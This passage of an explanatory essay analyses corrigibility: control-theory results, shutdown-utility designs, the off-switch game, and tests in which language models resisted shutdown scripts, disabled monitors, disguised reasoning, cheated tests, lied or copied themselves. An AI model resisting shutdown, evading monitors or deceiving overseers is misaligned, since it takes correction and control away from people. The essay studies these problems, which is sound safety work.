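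We can now add a counter *z* that accumulates past errors, so that *z*′ = *x*, and have the system push with *u* = −*kx* − *z*. The counter changes whenever *x* is not 0, so the system can come to rest only at *x* = 0. At that point *z* is 1, the strength of the overseer's push. The counter can produce the same constant signal as the overseer, and the system uses it to cancel her push.

The *internal model principle* generalizes this. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag roughly describes it as saying that a system that adapts to a class of disturbances must contain a subsystem that can generate every disturbance in the class. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it in the mid-1970s for linear systems whose regulation survives small changes to the system itself. For example, a system can cancel a constant push with a counter, but to cancel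 a push that rises and falls smoothly every 24 hours, it needs an internal component that also oscillates every 24 hours.

This suggests that an AI system that perfectly cancels its overseer's regular interference must contain a part that matches the pattern of that interference, even if nobody put it there. An auditor might look for that part. But the theorem is much weaker than the claim that resisting people requires understanding them.

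The "model" can be very thin. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) notes that the model needed for a constant disturbance requires no calibration at all. The counter holds no information about who is pushing or why, and a steady draught would leave it with the same number. The theorem also concerns exact regulation, whereas a system that can tolerate an error of 0.1 needs only *k* = 11 and no counter. Moving the customers' records to the new server either succeeds or fails, so an agent that compensates for 99 per cent of an engineer's interference may well have done enough.

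The signals in the theorem come from a generator that follows fixed rules. An overseer who sees that her interventions aren't working will try something else, so she isn't such a generator unless its rules cover everything she might learn and decide. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, but the proof of necessity uses the signals that a system has to follow, such as a changing temperature setting. Even when signals follow fixed rules, the condition may be stronger than necessary for a system that only has to reject disturbances.

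Later versions of the theorem change its assumptions. Sontag doesn't require regulation to be robust, or the system to be divided beforehand into a controller and the thing it controls, so his version better fits something like Flint's tree. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) finds one assumption of Wonham and Hepburn's version difficult to motivate. That version also assumes that the controller already solves its regulation problem, and the presence of a model follows from that success. We therefore can't use it to predict that a capable system will acquire a model of its overseer and then succeed.

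The theorem doesn't cover shutdown. In these examples, the overseer's push is a signal added to a system that keeps running. When she cuts the engine, the system's opposing push stops too, however accurately it matched her last one. A model of the overseer could still help the system act before she does, but that involves planning, which the principle doesn't cover.

### Robustness in one place, fragility in another

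Engineers often find that making a system better at handling one disturbance makes it worse at handling others. The discussion so far has assumed no such tradeoff. If AI systems do face one, overseers might hope that a system that becomes more robust to broken cables also becomes less able to withstand human intervention.

The classic result is Hendrik Bode's sensitivity integral, from the 1940s. A disturbance can be a slow drift, a fast vibration or a mixture of frequencies. Let *S*(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that 0.1 means the system suppresses it tenfold and 2 means that feedback makes it twice as bad. For a linear system that is stable without feedback, and that responds weakly enough to very high frequencies,

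∫ ln |*S*(ω)| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from 0 upwards. Suppression at some frequencies has to be balanced by amplification at others. Suppressing disturbances tenfold over a band one unit wide contributes −2.3. If the system can spread the cost over a band 2.3 units wide, it makes disturbances there about 2.7 times as large. If it has 23 units available, it amplifies them by only about 10 per cent. For a system whose errors grow by themselves at the rate *a*, the integral is π*a* instead of 0, so there is a cost even before the system suppresses anything.

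In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed a broader version of the trade-off. They argue that designing a system for high performance makes it robust to the disturbances its designers planned for, but fragile to rare disturbances and to flaws in the design. Their best-known example is a forest that must be protected from fires, and a simplified version of it shows the effect.

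Suppose a forest has a western and an eastern half, each of 100 hectares. A ranger can afford enough firebreaks to divide it into 12 plots, and each fire burns one whole plot. Nine fires out of ten start in the west. The ranger minimizes the average loss by making nine small plots in the west and three large ones in the east. The table compares this division with an equal one, and with a ranger who can afford 24 plots.

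| Plots in west + east | Average loss as planned | Average loss if nine in ten fires start in the east | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 | 16.7 ha | 16.7 ha | 16.7 ha |
| 9 + 3 | 13.3 ha | 31.1 ha | 33.3 ha |
| 18 + 6 | 6.7 ha | 15.6 ha | 16.7 ha |

With 12 plots, the design that does better on the expected fires does almost twice as badly as the equal division when the pattern changes. But the ranger with 24 plots does better than the equal division of 12 whether or not the pattern changes. The trade-off holds for a fixed amount of resources. Similarly, under Bode's integral, a system with a wider band of usable frequencies can spread the added sensitivity to disturbances more thinly across them. A more capable AI system may have both more resources and a wider band, so we can't infer from these trade-offs that it will stay fragile to its overseer's interventions.

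But extra resources help only against the disturbances they act on. A disease that can cross firebreaks kills the trees in all three forests, however many plots they are divided into. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives two examples that are closer to an overseer's position. In both, the weak point is in the part that provides the robustness. The internet copes very well with changes in traffic but is highly sensitive to bugs in the network software. Complex organisms withstand large changes in their environment but can easily die if microbes, poison or injury damage the mechanism that regulates them.

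An overseer can benefit from such a weak point only if she can find and reach it, and only if the system still hasn't been optimized to handle it. The A2C agent in the off-switch gridworld lost reward whenever someone interrupted it in training, so interruptions were among the things it was optimized to handle, like fires in the west, and it learned to press the button. An agent that has never lost reward through an interruption may be much less prepared for one.

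How designers weigh rare losses also matters. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* modifies the forest model so that the designer dislikes very large fires more than their contribution to the average loss would justify. The resulting design performs slightly worse on average but makes disasters far less likely. In our forest, a cautious ranger with 12 plots would choose the equal division, which loses another 3.3 hectares on average but halves the largest possible fire. For most goals, an early shutdown is a total loss. If developers train agents to avoid rare total failures, and shutdowns count as such failures in training, the agents may lose a fragility that overseers rely on.

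### Surviving the loss of a server

One of Flint's readers reached a similar conclusion from ordinary engineering. He at first liked the idea of recognizing an optimizer as the part of a system where small changes do the most damage. But then he thought of a well-built AI, which should survive losing one of its servers, corrupted data on a hard drive, and ideally even minor bugs in its own source code. Such an AI would still be the engine of optimization and the rest of the world its object, but the engine would not be brittle.

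Flint agreed that duality is a poor test of whether a system contains something like an AI. He thought most AI systems of the time were highly dualistic because they ran on reliable computers that were mostly undisturbed by their surroundings, and that this made them somewhat brittle. He wanted a system whose core tends to return to a stable configuration after a disturbance, though developers could instead protect the computers better so that disturbances rarely reached them. He expected building such a system to require a significant change in how people think about AI.

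The first approach makes some perturbations rarer without changing the tolerated set. The second widens the set to include perturbations to the engine, which developers have good commercial reasons to want. If an agent runs on three servers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing during the night, all three will fail on about one night in a million. Someone who builds this isn't trying to resist an overseer, and an engineer with a list of the three servers can still turn them all off.

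The engineer will find it harder to correct the agent if its core repairs itself. Suppose a program checks the agent's weights against a backup every minute and restores the backup whenever they differ. This protects the agent from a failing disk. But if the engineer retrains the agent and installs the new weights, they also differ from the backup, so the program restores the old ones within a minute. To make her correction last, she has to change the backup as well, or give the program some way to tell her new weights from damage.

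## Can an optimizer withstand accidents and still accept correction?

The repair program restores the old weights because its target is one particular set of weights. If its target were whichever weights the engineer last approved, it would repair damage from a failing disk just as well, and it would protect her new weights instead of overwriting them.

This is the main reply to the argument that growing capability brings oversight inside the tolerated set. The tolerated set depends on the target as well as on the system's ability to reach it, so designers can try to choose a target that includes being correctable. For the copying agent, the target set could contain two groups of states:

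- Nobody has told the agent to stop, and every record is on the new server.
- Somebody has told the agent to stop, and it has stopped.

Suppose a mouse chews through the stop button's cable. If the engineer then presses the button, the command never arrives, and the agent ends up outside both groups. An agent that looked far enough ahead would therefore repair the cable, and a more capable agent would be better at repairing it.

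*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls for an agent that does roughly both. The agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage, and any new agents it creates should be corrigible too.

An optimizer that withstands accidents and still accepts correction would accept constraints it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers what could make a superintelligent agent do this. The agent might be unable to get around the constraints, but that contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. Its architecture might make getting around them impossible at any level of capability, but nobody has demonstrated such an architecture. Otherwise the agent has to value accepting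 the constraints, and giving an agent the right values is the alignment problem again.

Most of the designs below try to give the agent suitable values. The target with two groups isn't enough by itself, because an agent could reach it by preventing anyone from telling it to stop, or by tricking someone into telling it to stop and then complying. The designers also have to decide how the agent compares the two groups.

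### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Soares and colleagues study an agent that acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent has a normal utility function *U*_N for when the programmers don't press the button and a shutdown utility function *U*_S for when they do.

Suppose finishing the copy is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down on command is worth *c*, and the engineer will press the shutdown button with probability 0.3. If the agent leaves her alone, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3*c* = 7 + 0.3*c*. If it sends a false report that keeps her from pressing the button but lowers its payoff by 0.5, it gets 9.5, so it will lie whenever *c* is below about 8.3. If *c* is above 10, it does better by frightening her into pressing the button. Only values in between are safe, and that range shrinks as the loss from lying gets smaller.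 The range also moves when the value of finishing the copy changes. If finishing becomes worth 20, a *c* of 9 is far too low to prevent the lie.

*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment automatically. When somebody presses the button, the agent gets *U*_S plus a compensation term that depends on its first action *a*:

f(*a*) = E[*U*_N | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*_S | pressed; *a*]

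The agent now expects the same utility whether or not anybody presses the button. Leaving the engineer alone is worth 10 in both cases, and sending the false report is worth 9.5 in both, so the agent leaves her alone. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any utility, however little, merely to change the probability of a press.

The agent won't accept any loss of utility to keep the button working either. Suppose it starts helper programs on other machines, and making them obey stop commands would lower its utility by 0.01. It won't do so, even if the designers have set *U*_S to −1,000 for cases where the helpers keep running after a shutdown.

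| Helpers | Value if nobody presses | *U*_S if somebody presses | Compensation | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey stop commands | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignore stop commands | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses helpers that nobody can stop. A larger penalty wouldn't change that choice, because the compensation refunds the whole penalty. The agent will stop if the command arrives, but the compensation also leaves it with no reason to help the command arrive, so it wouldn't mend the chewed cable if mending it took any effort.

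The agent also plans as if nobody will press the button, which can lead it to "manage the news". In an example by Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm built, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. An agent that can't reach its button might do something destructive after bad news so that people would press it.

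*Causal indifference* corrects both faults. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) credits it to a 2016 proposal by Taylor. The agent imagines that something outside its control sets the button to "pressed" or "not pressed", and chooses the plan with the highest total score across the two cases. Obedient helpers now score 9.99 + 0, and disobedient ones score 10 − 1,000. The arm no longer helps, because setting the button to "not pressed" doesn't affect the coin. This agent would also mend the cable, since it has to be ready to stop.

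But the agent has no reason to keep the engineer informed. If the records are going to the wrong server and she doesn't know, the agent loses nothing by not telling her. Both kinds of indifference therefore depend on the assumption that an agent that doesn't care what she decides will still leave her able to decide well.

### Treating the command as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, gives the agent a reason to let people switch it off. The agent is trying to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off. In this design, the human's intervention gives the agent information about its target.

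Suppose the act is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6, because the human allows the act only when it is good. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.8*e* = 0.6 − 1.4*e*

This is better than 0 as long as *e* is below about 43 per cent, so the agent will defer to a fairly unreliable human.

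If the agent learns more and becomes 99 per cent sure that the act is good, acting at once is worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, and waiting is worth 0.99 − 1.01*e*. The agent then defers only if the human errs less than about 2 per cent of the time.

| Agent's probability that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Agent defers if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | 43% |
| 67% | 0 | 50% |
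| 90% | 0.7 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.997 | 0.2% |

The human has the most room for error when the agent is undecided between acting and switching itself off. That room shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that it should act. Greater capability can therefore undermine this design simply by helping the agent learn what people want.

Bypassing the human isn't necessarily bad. Suppose the human errs 5 per cent of the time and the agent is 99 per cent sure. If the agent's confidence is justified, bypassing the human gains about 0.03 more on average than waiting. But if the true probability is still 60 per cent, bypassing is worth −0.2 on average, while waiting would have been worth 0.53. The agent bypasses the human in both cases because it goes by its own estimate. We want an off switch mostly for cases in which that estimate is wrong, but an overconfident agent doesn't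 defer in those cases.

*The Off-Switch Game* made particular assumptions about the agent's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops those assumptions and works out what the agent will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The agent's choice depends on only five statistics. According to Nayebi, later work found that when each side sees only part of the situation, giving the human more information can make the agent less likely to wait for the human's decision.

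The design also assumes that the agent is already trying to serve the human, and that the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction, expecting to object if it does something alarming. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it will accept evidence about that. But it has no uncertainty about whether satisfaction is the right goal, so it will resist being switched off when people want it to stop drugging them.

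### Having no preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley's theorem concerns agents that prefer what would happen if the shutdown button were left unpressed. Thornley proposes training agents without this preference. Such agents would prefer one trajectory, or complete course of events, to another only if both are equally long. The copying agent would prefer copying 1,000 records in two hours to copying 900 in two hours, but it would have no preference between copying for two hours and copying for five.

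Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. If the agent were exactly indifferent between the two lengths, one extra record in the five-hour trajectory would make it prefer the longer trajectory, and it might then resist being shut down after two hours. The extra record doesn't create a preference in an agent that lacks one.

Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds where they collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers rewarded the agents for two things. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given how long it runs. *Neutrality* measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

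Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that it runs for length *l*. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them nine times out of ten. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much. If a neutral agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 9 in a long one, it collects 5 on average, although it could have collected 9 every time. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because it collects as many coins as possible for each run length. Thorstad calls the loss a *safety tax*.

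Making an agent neutral about when its run ends also makes it worse at withstanding accidents. If a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a perfectly neutral robot vacuum would let its battery run out instead of returning to its dock about half the time. Designers could stop counting a flat battery as an ending, but then they would have to list which endings the agent may avoid. Retraining, by contrast, needn't shorten a run at all, so the agent could still prefer to avoid it unless the designers count it as an ending.

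Hudson (2026) raises another problem in *Corrigibility Transformation*. Suppose a stop command fails one time in a thousand. When the agent compares its longer trajectories, it considers only those in which it is still running, so it plans for the failure as if it were certain.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson proposes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. First, the designers let the agent refuse updates, including shutdowns, without penalty. Because the agent can simply refuse, it has no reason to prevent updates by other means, such as cutting a cable or deceiving an engineer.

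The designers then replace the goal. Each action *a* has two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. The new reward for both versions is what the agent would expect to achieve under the old goal by taking *a* and refusing updates, and the accepting version also gets a small bonus δ.

With a bonus of 1 point, the choices on the off-switch board are worth the following:

| Route | Shutdown signals | Value under the old goal | New reward |
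|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 42 | 42 |
| Direct | Accept | −29 | 43 |
| By the button | Refuse | 38 | 38 |
| By the button | Accept | 38 | 39 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts the signal. It aims only at the reward it gets as soon as it chooses, so it loses nothing if somebody shuts it down afterwards. Hudson proves that this agent performs as well as the original until somebody sends an update.

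The proof assumes that the agent is *myopic*, meaning that it pursues only the immediate reward. It also covers only updates that arrive through channels the designers have designated. The agent may prevent an engineer from unplugging the server if the designers didn't designate that as a channel.

Even the designated channels aren't entirely safe. Hudson points out that the agent has no reason to avoid blocking a channel if doing so doesn't lower its reward, and that it may also block one as a side effect of its work. For example, if the fastest copying route uses up all the capacity of the line that carries stop commands, the agent will take that route. The new reward also gives the agent no incentive to repair a broken line. Much like an agent with utility indifference, it accepts correction but doesn't protect the channels that deliver it.

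Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by exploiting the tests. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they had only the ordinary goal and were told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to almost none.

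They still cheated about as often as before, in roughly nine cases out of ten. This fits the design, which is meant to make the model accept correction, not to improve the goal that needs correcting. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on the transformed reward, the version the theory describes.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi first gives a reason not to put everything into one reward. He considers agents that maximize the discounted sum of a single reward in environments with three features:

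- The agent can shut down, after which its reward is 0 forever.
- It can tamper with its reward, after which it receives a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still earn the agent a positive reward.

Nayebi concludes that no single reward can make such agents corrigible in all environments of this kind. An agent gets some reward for continuing during a catastrophe and none for shutting down, and tampering gets it more reward than any honest course of action.

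The result depends heavily on these features. They fix the reward for shutdown at 0, which rules out compensation, and they guarantee that tampering is possible and increases the agent's reward. The result also doesn't cover Hudson's agent, because that agent ignores future rewards. So the result shows only that the most obvious kind of maximizer won't be corrigible in a world like this, not that corrigibility is impossible for agents with a single reward.

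Nayebi instead scores five things separately, in order of priority: deferring to the human, leaving the off switch as it is, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He adds the scores with weights large enough that a lower-priority score can't outweigh a higher-priority one. Suppose we keep only deference and the task. Waiting for approval scores +1 for deference, bypassing the human scores −1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. By bypassing the human, the agent can gain at most 20 on the task, but it loses more than 20 on deference if deference has a weight above 10. Including the other three scores requires larger gaps between the weights.

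This works because the task reward has a limit. If a more capable agent could earn a reward of 1,000, a weight of 11 would no longer protect anyone.

The score for the off switch penalizes the agent for any change it makes to the probability that the switch works, including an increase. If mice chewed through the switch's cable, an agent that mended it would therefore lose points. The score discourages the agent from disabling a working switch, but doesn't reward it for protecting the switch from accidental damage.

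The agent also has to learn the five scores from data. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation is at most *C*(ε₁ + 4ε₂), where ε₁ measures how far the agent's planning falls short of the best possible, ε₂ is the largest error in its learned scores, and *C* is small if the designers leave wide safety margins. For example, with *C* = 0.3 and both errors at 0.05, the probability is at most 7.5 per cent. But ε₂ covers every possible situation, including those unlike anything in training. Nayebi regards learning the scores accurately as an ordinary machine-learning problem, but this is also the step where a learned target is most likely to go wrong.

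The guarantee for many decisions is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and *M* is the largest possible total score for one round. One of the margins is always smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while *M* is more than four times that weight. The requirement can be met only if γ is below 1/9, so the theorem covers only agents that value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. With γ at 0.1, the bound also grows about tenfold with each additional round, so it soon exceeds 100 per cent and becomes uninformative. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that plan long projects, which are the ones people worry about.

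### A basin for corrigibility

These designs add something to an agent that would otherwise have reason to resist correction. Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) instead starts from an agent that tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences. The overseer wants the agent to stop when she presses the button and doesn't want to be misled, so the agent stops and doesn't mislead her. Because accepting correction is part of its goal, the agent doesn't need a finely balanced reward to make it comply.

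Christiano argues that such an agent doesn't need to know her preferences exactly. Even with a rough idea of them, it can tell that she would like the idea to become more accurate, so it will help her correct its mistakes. When it builds a successor, it will try to give the successor her preferences and not its own distorted version of them. He concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", and that designers only have to get the agent somewhere inside it.

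Suppose *d* is the distance between the agent's target and what the overseer wants. The overseer and the agent together remove half of this error before each new generation of the system adds 0.05, so *d* becomes *d*/2 + 0.05. If *d* starts at 0.2, it falls to 0.15, then 0.125, and approaches 0.1. Now suppose that an agent stops helping with correction when *d* is above 0.3, and that no error is removed without its help. If *d* starts at 0.4, it grows to 0.45, then 0.5, and keeps growing. Small errors therefore don't accumulate inside the basin, but a single large error can still push the system out of it.

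On this view, capability helps keep the system in the basin, because a smarter agent predicts more accurately what its overseer would object to. Christiano thinks judging whether a plan would mislead somebody is fairly easy, and much easier than devising a misleading plan. If today's systems can make that judgment well enough, their successors should be able to as well.

But Christiano's argument requires the agent to use its predictions to please the overseer. The copying agent with the fixed target could use the same predictions to choose a false report that she would believe. The argument therefore depends on training having produced the right kind of target, which greater capability doesn't ensure. Christiano concedes that his argument mostly concerns situations like those in training, and that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against failures in unfamiliar ones. He hopes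 that adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a system fail, will deal with these failures.

Yudkowsky has a related worry that a principle that works in a weak system could lead to extreme behaviour when a much smarter system reconsiders it. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle the system examines. Both are predictions about how future systems will represent what they learn. Clark, who conjectures that the basin lies in the opposite direction, finds no result that settles the matter.

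Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a stricter view, arguing in his overview *0. CAST* that it is probably a bad idea to train for corrigibility as one desirable property among many. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose that an AI system's overriding objective should be to empower designated people, its *principals*, to guide, correct and control it. Such a system would copy records only because its principals asked it to.

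Other goals are excluded because they give the system something to lose from correction. Suppose an agent values being correctable at 5 and, while it is weak, values finishing its project at 1. It will accept a correction that ends the project. If it becomes capable enough to achieve something worth 50, it will resist correction. Nayebi prevents this by limiting the task reward, and Harms does so by leaving the task out of the agent's goals.

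A target with only one part should also be simpler to learn, but essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025. In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Gillen doubts that training for corrigibility alone would improve a superintelligence's behaviour on a sufficiently early try. Harms thinks this approach is the most plausible way to build a superintelligence without losing control. They disagree mainly about how close a first attempt would come to the intended target, and whether people could still correct what they had missed.

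### Obeying an overseer who can't judge

An agent can obey every command and still decide what the commands will be, by deceiving or manipulating its programmers. One response is to penalize such behavior. Soares and colleagues object that an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers will then search for ways to influence them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil, when a sensible engineer would redesign the toaster.

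Carey and Everitt set out two requirements besides obedience. The agent must ensure that its overseer is *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue would do more harm than stopping it. The agent must also be *cautious*, so that people can always shut it down without ending up worse off than some neutral level.

Caution is meant to close a loophole in which an agent is honest and obedient, and has a working off switch, but has made stopping it too harmful. Suppose the copying agent deletes each original record before checking the copy. By three o'clock, stopping it would leave thousands of customers with no usable record anywhere. The engineer dislikes what it is doing, but she sensibly lets it finish.

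Carey and Everitt prove that an agent will benefit the human on average, or at least do no harm, if it is obedient, ensures that she is vigilant, and is cautious. None of the earlier designs they examine, including both kinds of indifference and the approach behind the off-switch game, meets all three conditions without strong assumptions. An agent could be designed to meet them directly, but it would need to know the human's true utility function to tell whether she was vigilant. If the designers could specify that function, they would have much less need to correct the agent.

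Even these conditions allow some manipulation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant overseer might let it continue because the benefits outweigh the harm. This is a serious gap if the additional computing power later lets the agent resist her.

Shutdown is also hard to define. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent constructing a building should drop all its machinery at once, which might hurt people nearby, or spend days taking down what it has built. A designer who trains the copying agent on a single machine might teach it that stopping means ending its own process. A more capable version that uses helpers could end its own process while the helpers went on copying.

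### Telling a correction from an attack

An agent that accepts every correction also accepts those of anyone who steals the engineer's password. What Flint calls retargetability therefore helps the thief as much as the engineer. If the agent resists some corrections, it needs a way to decide which are genuine, and it can get this wrong. Chin describes the mistake as confusing an obstacle that the agent should overcome with one that it shouldn't.

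Suppose that the agent receives 990 genuine commands and 10 forged ones, and that its test detects 90 per cent of forgeries and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of genuine commands. It will then refuse 9 forgeries and about 20 genuine commands, so most of the commands it refuses will come from its real overseer. A more capable agent could have a better test, but the genuine commands that look most suspicious may be those the overseer sends in a hurry, from an unusual place, because something has gone badly wrong.

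An agent with designated channels doesn't have to make this decision, because it accepts whatever arrives through them. The people who run the channels then have to keep thieves out, and somebody has to decide who may use them. Hudson warns that people could use corrigibility to redirect an agent from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves private interests. A reader of Christiano's essay raised the related case of an AI system that enforces a treaty between two parties. If either party can correct the system, the treaty binds neither of them. Another suggestion was to let a court correct it, but people would then have to design the court.

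The agent needn't treat every kind of correction alike. The company could let any engineer on duty stop the copying agent but require two engineers to approve a new destination, because a forged stop command would waste a night's work, while a forged destination could send every customer's record to the thief. This arrangement suits an agent that people can stop safely at any time. It is less suitable for one that runs an electricity network, because a shutdown may be all an attacker wants.

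## What have tests and incidents with AI systems shown?

The designs for correctable agents exist mainly as proofs and small experiments, so most of the evidence about capable systems comes from ordinary language models. Researchers give a model tools and a task on a computer, arrange for a shutdown to interrupt it, and count how often the model prevents the shutdown. Chin notes that groups at Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research have independently seen models try to avoid shutdown and use deception or pressure to keep running. In a few cases, models tried to copy themselves to another machine.

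A copy could keep running after the original stopped, so the system would recover from the shutdown. In most tests, though, the model acts beforehand, and the shutdown never takes effect.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade ran the most thorough of these tests. As Thorstad describes them, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, reports more than 100,000 trials in total.

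OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they added that the model should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

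The placement of the instruction also mattered. *The Law of Stop* reports that models were consistently more likely to resist shutdown when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the *system prompt*. One might expect the opposite, since developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message. The paper gives a maximum resistance rate of 97 per cent for models explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. That is well above the 72 per cent in Thorstad's account, perhaps because the higher figure includes the runs with the system prompt.

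In a later round of Palisade's tests, models also resisted shutdown more often when told they would "never run again", TRT World reported. Palisade acknowledged at the time that nobody had a robust explanation for the resistance.

Thorstad doesn't find the high rates of resistance surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to see the shutdown as anything but an interruption. He also points out that resisting did no serious harm, that the study used a single task, a maths test, and that when the models were told to allow shutdown, one of the 13 accounted for most of the resistance. These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from the results. But his last point applies only to runs with that instruction. An engineer who needs to stop an agent may not have given it beforehand, and without it, two other models resisted about nine times out of ten.

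The test also made resistance easy, because the shutdown script was on the computer where the model was working. An overseer who cut the power from another room would have stopped all 13 models. The models that resisted had this shutdown command in their tolerated set, but the test didn't include any other shutdown commands.

### Ambiguous instructions or a drive to survive?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar test in 2025 to find out why models resist shutdown. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter criterion for compliance than Palisade's. The model had to request the next problem at once, even though this would shut it down. If it looked around the computer first or tried to hand in its answers early, they counted that as non-compliance. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

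| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown matters more than any other instruction, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it has been wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown comes after it has finished the task | 100% |

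Whenever the model failed to comply after the simple warning, it had written in its reasoning that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the instructions hadn't made clear to the model whether solving the problems or allowing shutdown took priority. They would have expected a model that valued its own survival to resist when they threatened to wipe it, and also when the shutdown came after the task. The clarified instructions worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

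A member of Palisade's team replied that Palisade had never claimed that models wanted to survive, and agreed that the models resisted largely to finish the task. But the strongest instruction did not eliminate resistance in every model that Palisade tested. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in DeepMind's environment and found it less effective than DeepMind's own wording. The team took this as further evidence that behaviour depends heavily on wording.

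The Palisade researcher also pointed out that, with enough searching, one can find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour, and probably one that produces it. Readers therefore need to know how long the researchers searched. Palisade found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt, which suggests the behaviour wasn't rare in the models of the time.

The two teams therefore agree about most of what happened, and they agree that the models weren't clearly trying to survive. Flint's definition doesn't require that, so a model that disables a shutdown script to finish a maths test has withstood the shutdown. Soares predicted this behaviour when he described shutdown as one more obstacle. The runs in which the shutdown came after the task also fit his prediction, because stopping could no longer interfere with the task.

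One critic of the DeepMind study argued that the models were reasoning just as instrumental convergence predicts. The critic added that this reasoning could be dangerous even if a model doesn't carry a single goal from one task to the next, since it could work out the value of staying switched on afresh each time.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, people can add a rule that shutdown takes precedence, and models in the experiments obeyed such a rule. The critic thought such rules would cover only the behaviours someone had thought to list, and that training on longer tasks would strengthen the reasoning behind all the others. They disagree mainly about whether people will be able to set a more capable model's goals and limits in plain words.

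Another reader suggested training a goal into a model instead of writing it in the prompt, then testing whether clear instructions still prevent resistance. The same reader doubted that the simple warning had been ambiguous. If a teacher tells a student before a test to hand over his pen when asked, we wouldn't expect him to hide the pen.

### Goals in the prompt

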